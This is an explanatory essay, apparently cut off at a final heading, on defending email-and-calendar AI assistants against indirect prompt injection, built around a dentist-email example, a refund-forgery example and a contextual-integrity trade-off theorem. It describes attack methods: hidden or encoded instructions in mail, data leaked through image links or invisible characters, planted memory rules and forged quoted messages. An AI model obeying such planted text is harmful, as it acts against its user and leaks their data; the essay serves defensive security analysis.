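# Can a general-purpose AI assistant that reads all incoming data be made safe without understanding the context of each item?

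## How an AI assistant reads messages, and how a message can steer it

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a language model that uses tools such as a mailbox, calendar, file store or web browser on a person's behalf. People want assistants for office chores like sorting mail and moving meetings, and nearly all of that work starts from text that somebody else wrote. Most of this text is honest, but some is written to make the assistant act against its user, which security researchers call prompt injection. They disagree about how to defend against it. A developer could impose rules that treat every incoming message alike, regardless of who sent it or what the user asked for. Alternatively, the assistant could consider the sender and the user's request each time, as a human secretary does, though it would sometimes misjudge them.

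Suppose Ana has an assistant that can read and send her mail and edit her calendar. An email arrives under the name of her dentist's office. It says her Tuesday appointment has moved to Thursday at three, and asks her to change her calendar and reply to confirm.

### One run, from request to action

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, describes the machinery. The model's input is a conversation, meaning a list of messages, and each message carries a role label. "System" marks OpenAI's own messages, "developer" those of the company that built the application, "user" those of the person, "assistant" the model's earlier output, and "tool" whatever a program sends back. For Ana a run goes like this:

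1. The application assembles the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools with the syntax for calling each, and Ana's request: "Keep my calendar up to date."
2. The model produces a message addressed to the mail tool, asking for new mail.
3. The mail program returns the dentist's email, and the application appends it to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool".
4. The application calls the model again on the whole conversation, which now includes the email. The model produces its next message, perhaps a call to the calendar tool, perhaps a question for Ana.
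5. The loop repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn.

The model only writes text. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that ordinary code scans the model's output for commands in an agreed syntax, runs the search or sends the email, and puts the result into the next prompt.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

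$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, which the system samples from the model $f$. The model's inputs are the user's request $p$, the record $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and any memory $M_t$ kept from earlier sessions. The dentist's email is in $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, so it is an input to the next action, just as Ana's request is. Nothing in the formula gives Ana's request more weight, so any extra weight it carries comes from how $f$ was trained. A stranger with no access to Ana's calendar can therefore still write text that becomes an input to the next calendar change.

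### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes a conversation, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The role labels become marker tokens in that sequence. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a Japanese language model, reports that the developers had to decide how to represent each speaker and what to put between the messages. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) recorded the markers that several model families use and found entirely different token sequences for the same role. A marker for "tool" therefore means only what the model has learned from training.

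The application writes the labels, so the one on the dentist's email will normally be correct. The weak point is how the model uses a correct label. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the company trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. Extra training of this kind raised a small model's score on conflicts between developer and user messages from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Training improves how reliably a model follows the ranking it has learned, but the model still makes errors. An operating system, by contrast, enforces file permissions with separate code that checks every request, whatever the request says.

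In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe an experiment suggesting that role labels count for little inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on those activations. They then ran it on user messages from 200 real conversations, in four openly available models. When they relabelled those messages as tool output, the classifier still gave a probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user. The probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%. In these models, sounding like the user counted for more than the label did. All four are mid-sized, and larger ones may distinguish the roles more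 clearly.

Older software had a similar weakness that programmers learned to prevent. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the data separately, and the database engine never executes the data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no equivalent. He writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", and that existing defences try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks one.

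*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares language models to AT&T's phone network in the 1960s, which carried voices and control signals on the same channel. Callers could get free pay-phone calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone with a whistle from a cereal box. AT&T fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that language models can be fixed the same way, since their usefulness depends on letting the text they take in change what they do.

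### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation contained an instruction to print something else instead, and GPT-3 followed it. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. He hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, in which instructions and data would enter the model separately. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

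In a direct injection, the person talking to the assistant tries to override the instructions of its developer or operator. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in material that the assistant will read while working for someone else. In discussions of assistants, "injection" on its own usually means the indirect kind. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when human visitors could not see it. They also singled out email, because a sender can deliver the text straight to the target, and because an assistant that both reads and sends mail could spread it to other people's assistants like a computer worm. Incidents in commercial products have followed.

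In security, "untrusted input" means everything that reaches the assistant from someone other than its user, developer or operator. A genuine email from Ana's dentist is as untrusted as a forged one. Under OpenAI's guidelines, tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. But users can delegate authority implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. In such cases the model should use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious damage. Applying the rule therefore requires understanding the circumstances. OpenAI concedes that its production models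 do not yet fully follow these guidelines.

Defining an attack is difficult for the same reason. Siu and colleagues object to a widely used definition that counts any prompt inside incoming data as an injection, because it would class the real dentist's email to Ana as an attack. Under their definition, an attack occurs when the assistant follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not fit the user's task. This definition is better but harder to apply, because nobody can check the second condition from the email alone.

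### Two meanings of "context"

Engineers use "context", or "context window", for the text a model has available when it produces its next output. Context also means the circumstances that decide whether an action is right: who is asking, on what authority, about whom, and for what purpose. The text available to a model can easily omit these circumstances.

The "execution context" in the framework of Siu and colleagues is meant to hold everything that bears on whether an action is authorised. Three of its six parts are the inputs in the formula above: the request, the record of the run and the memory. The formula does not give the model the other three, which are the state of the outside systems, the list of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and a map of who may access what. Information about whether the email came from the dentist's real account reaches the model only if another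 part of the system checks the account and writes the result into the window. A longer window does not supply that information, and an attacker can write a false version of it into the email.

### The same email, four times over

The right response to the email about Ana's appointment depends on who sent it and on what she asked for.

| What Ana told the assistant | The dentist's office sent it | An impostor sent it |
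|---|---|---|
| "Keep my calendar up to date" | Move the appointment; reply if her instruction stretches that far | Leave the calendar alone and tell Ana |
| "Summarise my mail" | Report the change and the request; do nothing else | Report the message and any sign of forgery; do nothing else |

The email's wording is the same in every cell. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which approaches the problem through a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, uses test emails with a similar pattern. In one, a contracts department sends a draft agreement and mentions that an automatic confirmation would be fine. The assistant should send nothing if the user has asked only for a summary, but it should reply if the user has asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts.

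They also point out that a message can steer an assistant without giving it orders. Their example is a travel refund request which states that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that statement is true. Likewise, if the dentist's email left out both its requests and only reported the new time, an assistant with orders to keep the calendar current would face the same decision. A filter that removed every command from Ana's mail would not change this version of the email.

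Even when the email is genuine, it is unclear whether the assistant should reply, because "Keep my calendar up to date" does not mention writing to anyone. If the assistant reads the instruction narrowly and does not reply, the dentist waits for an answer and may give the slot away. If it reads the instruction broadly, it writes to outsiders whenever they ask, and an impostor learns that the address is in use and that Ana is free on Thursday. OpenAI wants the user and assistant to agree on a scope beforehand, covering which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, since people who have to confirm trivial steps get used to confirming everything.

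### What "safe" has to cover

Ana's assistant counts as safe only if it takes no action she has not authorised, leaks nothing, and still does the work she gave it.

Willison describes the unauthorised action as a "confused deputy" problem, an old term for a program that is tricked by someone with fewer permissions into misusing its own. Leaks need separate attention because they can happen even when the assistant doesn't appear to send anything. If an attacker gets the assistant to display an image whose web address contains Ana's private data, loading the image sends that data to whoever runs the server. Siu and colleagues make finer distinctions, requiring that the assistant pursue an authorised objective, that each action serve it, that instructions come from authenticated sources, and that information stay within its permitted boundaries.

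An assistant that never opened the mail would meet all four of those conditions, so the definition must also require it to do its work. This requirement also covers a failure that the other two miss. Greshake and colleagues warn that planted text can make a model summarise other people's emails wrongly. Ana would then have a false picture of her inbox, even though the assistant had sent and changed nothing.

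Safety in this sense is a property of the whole system, so a message may fool the model without harming Ana. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, does not count a prohibited action as a violation if other software blocks it before it happens.

People who work on the problem give three answers to whether such an assistant is possible. The first is that rules that ignore context are enough for a useful assistant if software outside the model enforces them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closest to this, since it treats the model as untrusted, but it also calls for rules that change with the task and so depend on some context. The second is that an assistant needs contextual judgement, which developers can make good enough. Siu and colleagues lean this way, though they admit that their checks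 may have no perfect implementation. The third is that neither rules nor judgement will be enough, so developers should build narrower systems instead of general assistants. In 2024, Schneier was already recommending specialised systems for some jobs, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

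## Why a useful general assistant must read what strangers send

The simplest way to protect Ana's assistant would be to keep strangers' messages away from it. The argument that this would make the assistant useless runs as follows:

1. Much of the work that people want done starts in messages that other people wrote.
2. Users cannot check every message first without doing much of the work themselves.
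3. So the assistant must read untrusted input.
4. In some of this work, the right next step depends on the content of a message.
5. So some untrusted input must be able to change what the assistant does.

The two conclusions hold if the three factual claims do. Researchers disagree mostly about how much incoming mail should affect an assistant's actions, and less about whether the assistant has to read it.

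### Work that starts in other people's messages

Companies advertise their assistants for this kind of work. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* suggests having the agent go through the past week's email every Monday at nine, summarize the important updates and propose a to-do list. In *Introducing Gemini Spark*, a traveller tells the agent to update an itinerary spreadsheet whenever a flight or hotel confirmation arrives. In *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, a user has the assistant add emailed invitations to the family calendar, with driving times.

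*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email and calendar assistant with similar duties. The assistant reports on a project's status, tells the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, and answers an email with the information the sender wants.

Advertising is weaker evidence than a record of what customers ask for. But even requests that seem to involve no outsider can require reading what other people wrote. To send today's schedule to one's boss, an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the assistant must read a calendar that may include other people's invitations, and text planted in one of them could change the email.

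### What current products read

Google's defaults depend on whether a feature can take actions. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending AI summaries of long email threads to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite. The summaries are on by default for anyone who has Gmail's "smart features" enabled. The agent features have no access to Gmail or Calendar until the user connects those apps. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the same policy in January for an earlier feature that answers questions from a person's mail and photos.

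Once connected, Gemini Spark can search the mailbox, reply to and forward messages, answer invitations and cancel events, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. A user who asks for the Monday recap directs Gemini to read everything that arrived that week, whoever sent it. This includes email from strangers, even though Google assures customers that Gemini works under their direction and does not read their email "indiscriminately".

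Microsoft told administrators that Copilot Chat in Outlook would cover a user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings. itelio's *New features coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, which reproduces a later version of the notice, puts the rollout between January and March 2026 and says most of the features needed no action from administrators. Microsoft says Copilot also archives, moves and deletes mail and creates inbox rules when the user asks. Newer Microsoft products need less prompting. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft Today*, reported in November on a preview of a briefing that picks out priorities from email, calendar and chats. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*, described an agent that stays active in the background.

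In September, *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude can also send and answer Gmail messages. The same week, *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (Egbon, 2026) advised readers not to let Claude send anything without their approval.

### Checking the messages first

To check the messages before the Monday recap, the user would have to read a week's mail, which is the chore they wanted to hand over. Checking a single email is quick but unreliable, because the user and the model may see different text.

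An attacker can hide text from human readers, as in the Bing Chat demonstration. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) adds that an instruction can also be in plain view but encoded so that a model can read it and a person cannot. Google warns Spark's users about hidden instructions in emails and documents. It adds that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

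Sometimes a user can read a whole message and still not know what to do. If the travel-refund request described earlier came to Ana at work, she could not tell from its text whether the department head had really approved it.

### When the message decides the next step

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use their refund example to argue against defences that block all influence from outside content. Such a defence stops a false claim of approval from triggering a payment, but it also makes the assistant ignore a true one, so an honest colleague goes unpaid. An assistant that always believed the claim would pay anyone who made it.

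A better assistant would look for the approval in the finance system or ask the department head, instead of relying on the email to decide whether to pay. The email would still affect what the assistant did, because it would prompt the check and supply the name and trip to look up. If the assistant had no record to check and nobody else to ask, it would have to believe the claim, refuse it or pass the question to Ana.

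Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by contrast, think it "very unlikely" that the choice and sequence of an email assistant's actions should depend on untrusted data. They believe the assistant could fix a plan before opening any mail and remain just as useful in most cases.

In one of their own examples, the assistant answers an email with the information its sender wants. It can commit in advance to reading the email, searching the mailbox and replying, but the sender still chooses what it searches for, and therefore what it discloses. They acknowledge that untrusted text could influence the recipients and contents of messages under such a plan. Both sides therefore accept that email affects the details of an action, but they disagree about whether it should affect which actions the assistant takes.

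That difference is smaller than it looks, because a plan can contain conditions. One schedule Google suggests for Spark is to notify the user when a flight is delayed and propose a new itinerary. The user wrote the plan, but if news of the delay comes by email, the email's content determines whether that part runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also concede that, for an assistant that manages files, committing to a fixed set of commands may be difficult when later commands depend on earlier results.

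The table below sorts some everyday tasks, most of them from the companies and researchers above. A task is data-dependent if the right next step depends on the content of an incoming message.

| Task | Kind | What the incoming text decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long email thread | Summary only | The content of the summary |
| Report the status of a project | Summary only | The content of the answer |
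| List the week's important updates | Summary only | What the user sees, and in what order |
| Tell regular collaborators about a holiday | Data-dependent | Who receives the message |
| Answer a sender's request for information | Data-dependent | What the assistant looks up and discloses |
| Add booking confirmations to an itinerary | Data-dependent | Whether to add an entry, and its details |
| Turn emailed invitations into calendar entries | Data-dependent | Which events to add, and when |
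| Propose a new itinerary after a flight delay | Data-dependent | Whether to do anything at all |
| Pay a travel refund if the department head approved it | Data-dependent | Whether to pay, or at least whether to check |

A single request can belong to both kinds. In Google's example, the request for a Monday recap also includes blocking out calendar time for focused work, and how much time the user needs may depend on what people ask of them in the week's mail.

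Ana could reduce the dependence by writing a precise rule for every kind of message, such as "Move an appointment only if the change comes from the dentist's known address, and never reply." Few people would do this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that users usually delegate in casual and ambiguous language, and "Keep my calendar up to date" is an example. Even with a precise rule, the assistant would have to get the new time from the incoming message.

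### Known senders, chosen messages and read-only assistants

If Ana's assistant accepted mail only from people she already knows, it would block an unknown attacker, but it would also block a new client, a recruiter, and her dentist's office writing from a new address. Chang and colleagues point out that blocking all untrusted sources can prevent the assistant from completing a task, since those sources may hold information the task needs.

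The rule also wouldn't keep attackers out. Someone who takes over a colleague's account is a known sender, and so is a dishonest colleague. Honest people also forward other people's text. In one set of tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague passes on an email from an outside contact. For these reasons, Chang and colleagues treat "trusted" as a label that the system's policy gives a source. The label does not guarantee that the content is harmless or authorise every instruction in it.

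The user could instead choose each item the assistant reads. Google already lets people forward an email to Gemini to start a task, so Ana could forward the dentist's message and nothing else. A malicious email that she never forwarded would never reach the model. This is reasonable for occasional jobs, but she would have to go through the inbox herself to find the messages worth forwarding. It fails for a question like "Which unread emails need replies first?", because Ana would need to know the answer before she could choose what to forward. SPSCC (2026), an American college, lists that question among the things users can ask Copilot.

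Choosing which message the assistant reads also doesn't limit what that message can make it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks for help answering an email that contains a hidden injection. The assistant searches the mailbox for other sensitive information and encodes it in the reply in invisible characters. Ana could approve each outgoing action instead of each incoming message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that to be a fairly light burden on a desktop screen and a heavier one by voice, and they warn that even a vigilant user might miss the invisible characters.

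A read-only assistant would avoid many of these dangers, because a stranger's text could not make it pay, send or delete anything. But it could do only the summary tasks in the table, and it could still mislead its user. If it reported that the department head had approved the refund, and left out that only the sender said so, Ana might pay the refund herself, giving the attacker the same result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list hiding information from the user among an attacker's likely goals, and a summary can do that by leaving out an urgent message.

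Removing the "send" button does not fully prevent such an assistant from acting. Chang and colleagues warn that an assistant with long-term memory may store a planted rule and treat it as trusted guidance in a later session. They cite a documented attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A read-only assistant would therefore need limits on what it can write to its own memory and on links and images that could carry data out.

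### Several narrow assistants instead of a general one

The remaining option is to give up on using one assistant for everything, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and several other organisations recommend. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as the agents and their defences both rely on the current class of language models. They argue that better models and better attack detection may help, but that such improvements will probably remain rules of thumb that a new attack can break. They compare the problem to adversarial examples, images altered to fool a vision model, which researchers have failed to eliminate in more than a decade.

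"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" advises developers to build agents for specific applications and offers six patterns for doing so. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

An assistant with a narrow job can do without some untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an assistant that only books appointments should see the free slots in a calendar but not the event descriptions, which it doesn't need and where an outsider could have planted text.

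Even an assistant limited to email and calendars, one of the paper's ten case studies of specific applications, has to read what strangers send. The paper considers three designs for it: asking the user to confirm actions, fixing the plan in advance, and having a separate model without tools read the mail. All three leave some way for planted text to affect an outgoing message. Narrowing what the assistant does limits the damage an attack can do, but a mail assistant that read no untrusted mail would be of little use.

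Splitting the work among separate assistants is also less convenient for the user. Creating calendar entries with driving times from emailed invitations requires a mailbox, a calendar and a map. If a separate assistant handled each, Ana would have to carry the details from one to the next herself, or let the assistants pass them along together with the stranger's text.

The verdict on general-purpose agents is an expert judgement about guarantees, made in June 2025. An assistant could resist nearly all attacks and still offer no guarantee. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, which is little if the assistant archives newsletters and a lot if it pays refunds. Models have improved greatly since 2025, but today's assistants still run on language models, so the condition Beurer-Kellner and colleagues attached to their verdict still applies.

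Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, called its approach very realistic and its trade-off unpopular. The industry has since moved towards more general assistants. Google made its agent, Spark, free in November 2026, and *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) listed shopping, calling businesses and managing the user's day among its abilities. Google offers Spark users no guarantee and tells them that their own active supervision is the most important protection. It also tells them to avoid tasks involving information or actions they consider sensitive, and to be especially watchful when the agent uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes their mail.

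## What theory shows about judging messages without their context

Better models might one day make Google's warnings unnecessary. But even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, which no current model does, an attacker could still steer it by lying. Ana's assistant would obey Ana and treat every sentence in her mail as information, but some of that information could be false.

### False facts survive perfect separation

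The travel-refund request described earlier works this way. If the department head never approved the payment, an assistant told to pay approved refunds pays a fraudster while following its instructions exactly.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue from first principles that a model that acts on data must produce outputs that reflect the data. Whoever writes the data can therefore influence the amount, recipient or date in a tool call without issuing a command. They expect separation to stop a large share of injections but not to solve the whole problem.

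A model can also confuse one kind of data with another. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an assistant reads into instructions, trusted data such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service, and untrusted data such as the body of the email. In their attack, the model wrongly treats part of the body as trusted data. The assistant still performs the task Ana set, but uses values supplied by the attacker. Defences that held ordinary instruction attacks to a success rate of 0.7% or less allowed up to 50% of these attacks to succeed.

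Better labelling inside the model might fix that, but it would not fix the problem with the refund request, because identifying exactly who wrote "the department head has approved this" does not establish whether it is true.

### Five facts that decide whether an action is right

Contextual integrity is a theory of which circumstances matter. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it in the early 2000s while studying surveillance technology such as cameras in public places. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts it with an older view that sorts information into public and private, or sensitive and not sensitive. Nissenbaum considers a flow of information appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects confidentiality. In an example from *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016),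 the norm becomes reciprocity if the listener is a friend, since friends tend to expect to hear about each other's problems.

According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), each norm must specify five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or confidentiality). It must also describe people by the roles in which they act. If Ana's dentist were also her cousin, a message from the dentist about Thursday at three could be a clinic's notice or an invitation to coffee.

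Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions of any kind. They treat an action as a flow that starts with whoever requested it and passes through the assistant to whoever or whatever it affects. For the email about Ana's appointment, the parameters look like this:

| Parameter | Question | Moving the appointment | Sending the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The dentist's office | The dentist's office |
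| Receiver | Who or what gets the result? | Ana's calendar | The dentist's office |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | Ana's | Ana's |
| Information type | What does the request ask for? | A new day and time for an entry | Word that Ana will come on Thursday at three |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | "Keep my calendar up to date" | Unclear, since Ana said nothing about replies |

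If an impostor wrote the email, the sender changes in both columns and the receiver changes in the last column, although the wording stays the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that many seemingly unrelated attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented policy gives a false authority.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, criticise published work on language models for leaving out parameters. One study they examined used only three of the five, and another mentioned none. If a check on Ana's outgoing mail ignored the receiver, it would treat a reply to her dentist and a reply to an impostor as the same act.

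A developer can use the theory to work out which facts matter, but still has to find those facts and decide which norm is right. Nissenbaum proposes judging a new practice by its effects on the people involved, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the setting. Reasonable people could apply that test and still disagree about whether an assistant may confirm appointments without being asked.

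### The trade-off theorem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that even when everyone agrees on the norm and the assistant knows which facts it needs, it faces an unavoidable trade-off if it cannot confirm one of them.

Let $w$ be a state of the world, including facts hidden from the assistant. Let $O(w)$ be all the information the assistant has when it decides: the email, the user's request, the history, its memory and the results of any checks. Let $\pi(o,a)$ be the probability that the assistant takes action $a$ after observing $o$.

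Now take two states. In $w^+$ the department head approved the refund, so paying is right. In $w^-$ an attacker invented the approval, so paying is wrong. Suppose the assistant observes the same thing in both, so that $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$. Then

$$\pi(O(w^-),a) + \bigl(1-\pi(O(w^+),a)\bigr) = 1$$

The first term is the chance that the assistant carries out the attack. The second is the chance that it blocks the legitimate payment.

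The assistant observes the same $o$ in both states, so it pays with the same probability $p = \pi(o,a)$ in each. The two error probabilities therefore sum to $p + (1-p) = 1$, so at least one of them is one half or more. An assistant that always responds to $o$ in the same way is certain to get one of the two states wrong.

The theorem applies to contextual judgement as well as to fixed rules. A more capable model may choose a better $p$, but it cannot work out which state is real by reasoning more about the same observation. Only a further check, which changes $O$, can reveal that.

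Context-blind defences do worse because they discard part of the observation. For example, a filter might receive only the text of the dentist's email and alone decide whether the assistant may change the calendar. That text is the same whether Ana said "Keep my calendar up to date" or "Summarise my mail". By the same proof, the filter's chance of allowing the change when she wanted only a summary and its chance of blocking the change when she wanted it add up to 1. An assistant that also considers her request can get both cases right.

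### A thousand refund claims

Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 refund requests, all claiming equally convincingly that the department head has approved them. The claim is true in 990 requests and forged in 10, and the assistant cannot check any of them. The first three rows of the table show the average results of three policies.

Then suppose the company gives the assistant access to an approvals database. The database confirms 900 of the true claims and none of the forged ones. The other 90 true approvals are missing from it, perhaps because the department head gave them in conversation.

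| Policy | True claims paid | True claims blocked | Forged claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, always pay | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| No check, never pay | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| No check, pay half at random | 495 | 495 | 5 |
| Pay confirmed claims and all the rest | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay confirmed claims only | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Pay confirmed claims and half the rest | 945 | 45 | 5 |

In the first three rows, the two error rates add up to 100%, as the theorem requires. For example, paying half the claims at random blocks 50% of the true ones and pays 50% of the forged ones. With the database, the company can avoid paying any forged claims while blocking 90 true ones instead of 990. The theorem now applies only to the 100 unconfirmed claims.

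Whether the assistant should pay an unconfirmed claim depends on the stakes. Let $q$ be the share of forged claims among those that look alike, $B$ the benefit of paying a true claim at once, and $H$ the harm of paying a forged one. If the assistant pays with probability $p$, its expected gain per claim, compared with not paying, is

$$p\,[(1-q)B - qH]$$

This is positive when

$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

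The right-hand side is the number of true claims for each forged one. Without the database it is 990/10, so paying is worthwhile if the harm is less than 99 times the benefit. For claims that the database doesn't confirm, it is 90/10, and the limit falls to 9 times. A failed check therefore raises the probability that a claim is forged from 1% to 10%. Because the gain is proportional to $p$, paying at random is never better than both always paying and never paying.

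Suppose each refund is €300, and a colleague whose claim is blocked still gets the money after a person reviews the claim. Paying at once then only saves time, worth perhaps €5, so the ratio of loss to benefit is 60. Without the database, paying every claim gains €4,950 and loses €3,000, a net gain of €1,950. With the database, paying only the confirmed claims gains €4,500 and loses nothing.

These figures are based on a fixed number of forgeries, but an assistant that pays every claim gives people a reason to forge more. With 17 forgeries instead of 10, paying every claim would lose money. The figures also come from an invented example. The theorem contains no rates, so it would hold even if only one claim in a million were forged.

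### Evidence an attacker cannot forge

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the theorem is conditional and does not prove that two such states exist in every deployment. Whether they exist depends on what the assistant can check, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If a trusted source correctly tells the assistant whether the payment is appropriate, the assistant can distinguish the two states and the trade-off disappears for that payment.

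They suggest cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a question to the user, or a comparison with outside records. Each can verify some claims but not others. They also prove that if every available combination of checks leaves at least one ambiguous pair, no combination avoids the trade-off entirely. They predict that such pairs will become more common as assistants gain autonomy, because attackers can keep inventing new circumstances. A company could counter this by limiting its assistant to payments that the assistant can look up.

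More text does not necessarily give the assistant more evidence. An attacker can write a false earlier message from Ana into the thread below an email. This tactic often worked in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments. A longer history that contains the forgery makes the attack more convincing. Ana's sent-mail folder is better evidence, provided that outsiders cannot write to it. If the quoted message is not there, the assistant has reason to doubt it.

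The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, but not that it is safe or correct. For example, a valid signature on the refund request would prove which account sent it, but the approval could still be fake.

An attacker may also pressure the assistant with the consequences of not acting, without faking anyone's identity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but the same sentence is an attack if the sender made it up, and checking the sender's address would not reveal which.

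### Defining an attack by who authorised it

Siu and colleagues also write their definition of an attack, which turns on authorisation, as a formula. Let $s$ be the source of an input that worked as an instruction and led to action $a_t$. An indirect prompt injection has occurred if

$$s \notin S_{auth,t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

Here $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, $o_0$ is the user's objective, and $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of the run so far. The function $H_a$ returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it does not.

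The paper's example is a user who asks an assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unconfirmed source, but it is not an attack because it serves the user's objective. If the user asks only for a summary of an email, and the email tells the assistant to send out customer data, that instruction is an attack because it comes from an unconfirmed source and does not serve the user's objective.

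The definition does not handle false facts well. $H_a$ depends only on the action, the record and the objective, so it has the same value for a true approval and a forged one if both leave the same record. If that value is 1, the forged refund does not count as an injection. If it is 0, the honest refund does count as one, assuming that its sender is unconfirmed and the claim counts as an instruction. A database check would separate the two, but only by adding new evidence to the record.

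Another example from Siu and colleagues conflicts with their formula for a secure action. In the example, a recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose the card. But the formula allows an unconfirmed source whenever the action serves the objective. It also separately requires every action to serve the objective, so its condition on sources never excludes anything. One repair would be to judge the choice of card separately from the purchase, by asking whether the user had left that choice to the website. This repair would depend entirely on working out what the user delegated.

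### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers would prefer a fix that doesn't require such judgement, and for SQL injection they found one. Parameterised queries keep the command separate from the data, which works because the database engine reads commands with a parser, a program that follows an exact grammar. A language model has no such parser, and Choi and colleagues found that even text a parser would reject can mislead a model about where one piece of data ends and another begins. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix, though this is his expert judgement about current technology, not a proof.

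An equivalent of parameterised queries for AI assistants would also fail to catch false information. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without checking whether the data is true, but an assistant that pays refunds needs to distinguish true claims from false ones.

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do once it is confused. He likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. A stranger has no right to edit Ana's calendar, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email can't edit it either. This rule would stop the impostor, but it would also stop the real dentist's office unless Ana had given the office permission to move its own appointments. The software could enforce that permission without understanding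 the email, but someone who knew the circumstances would have to grant it, and someone would have to confirm the sender.

### Models that process instructions and data together

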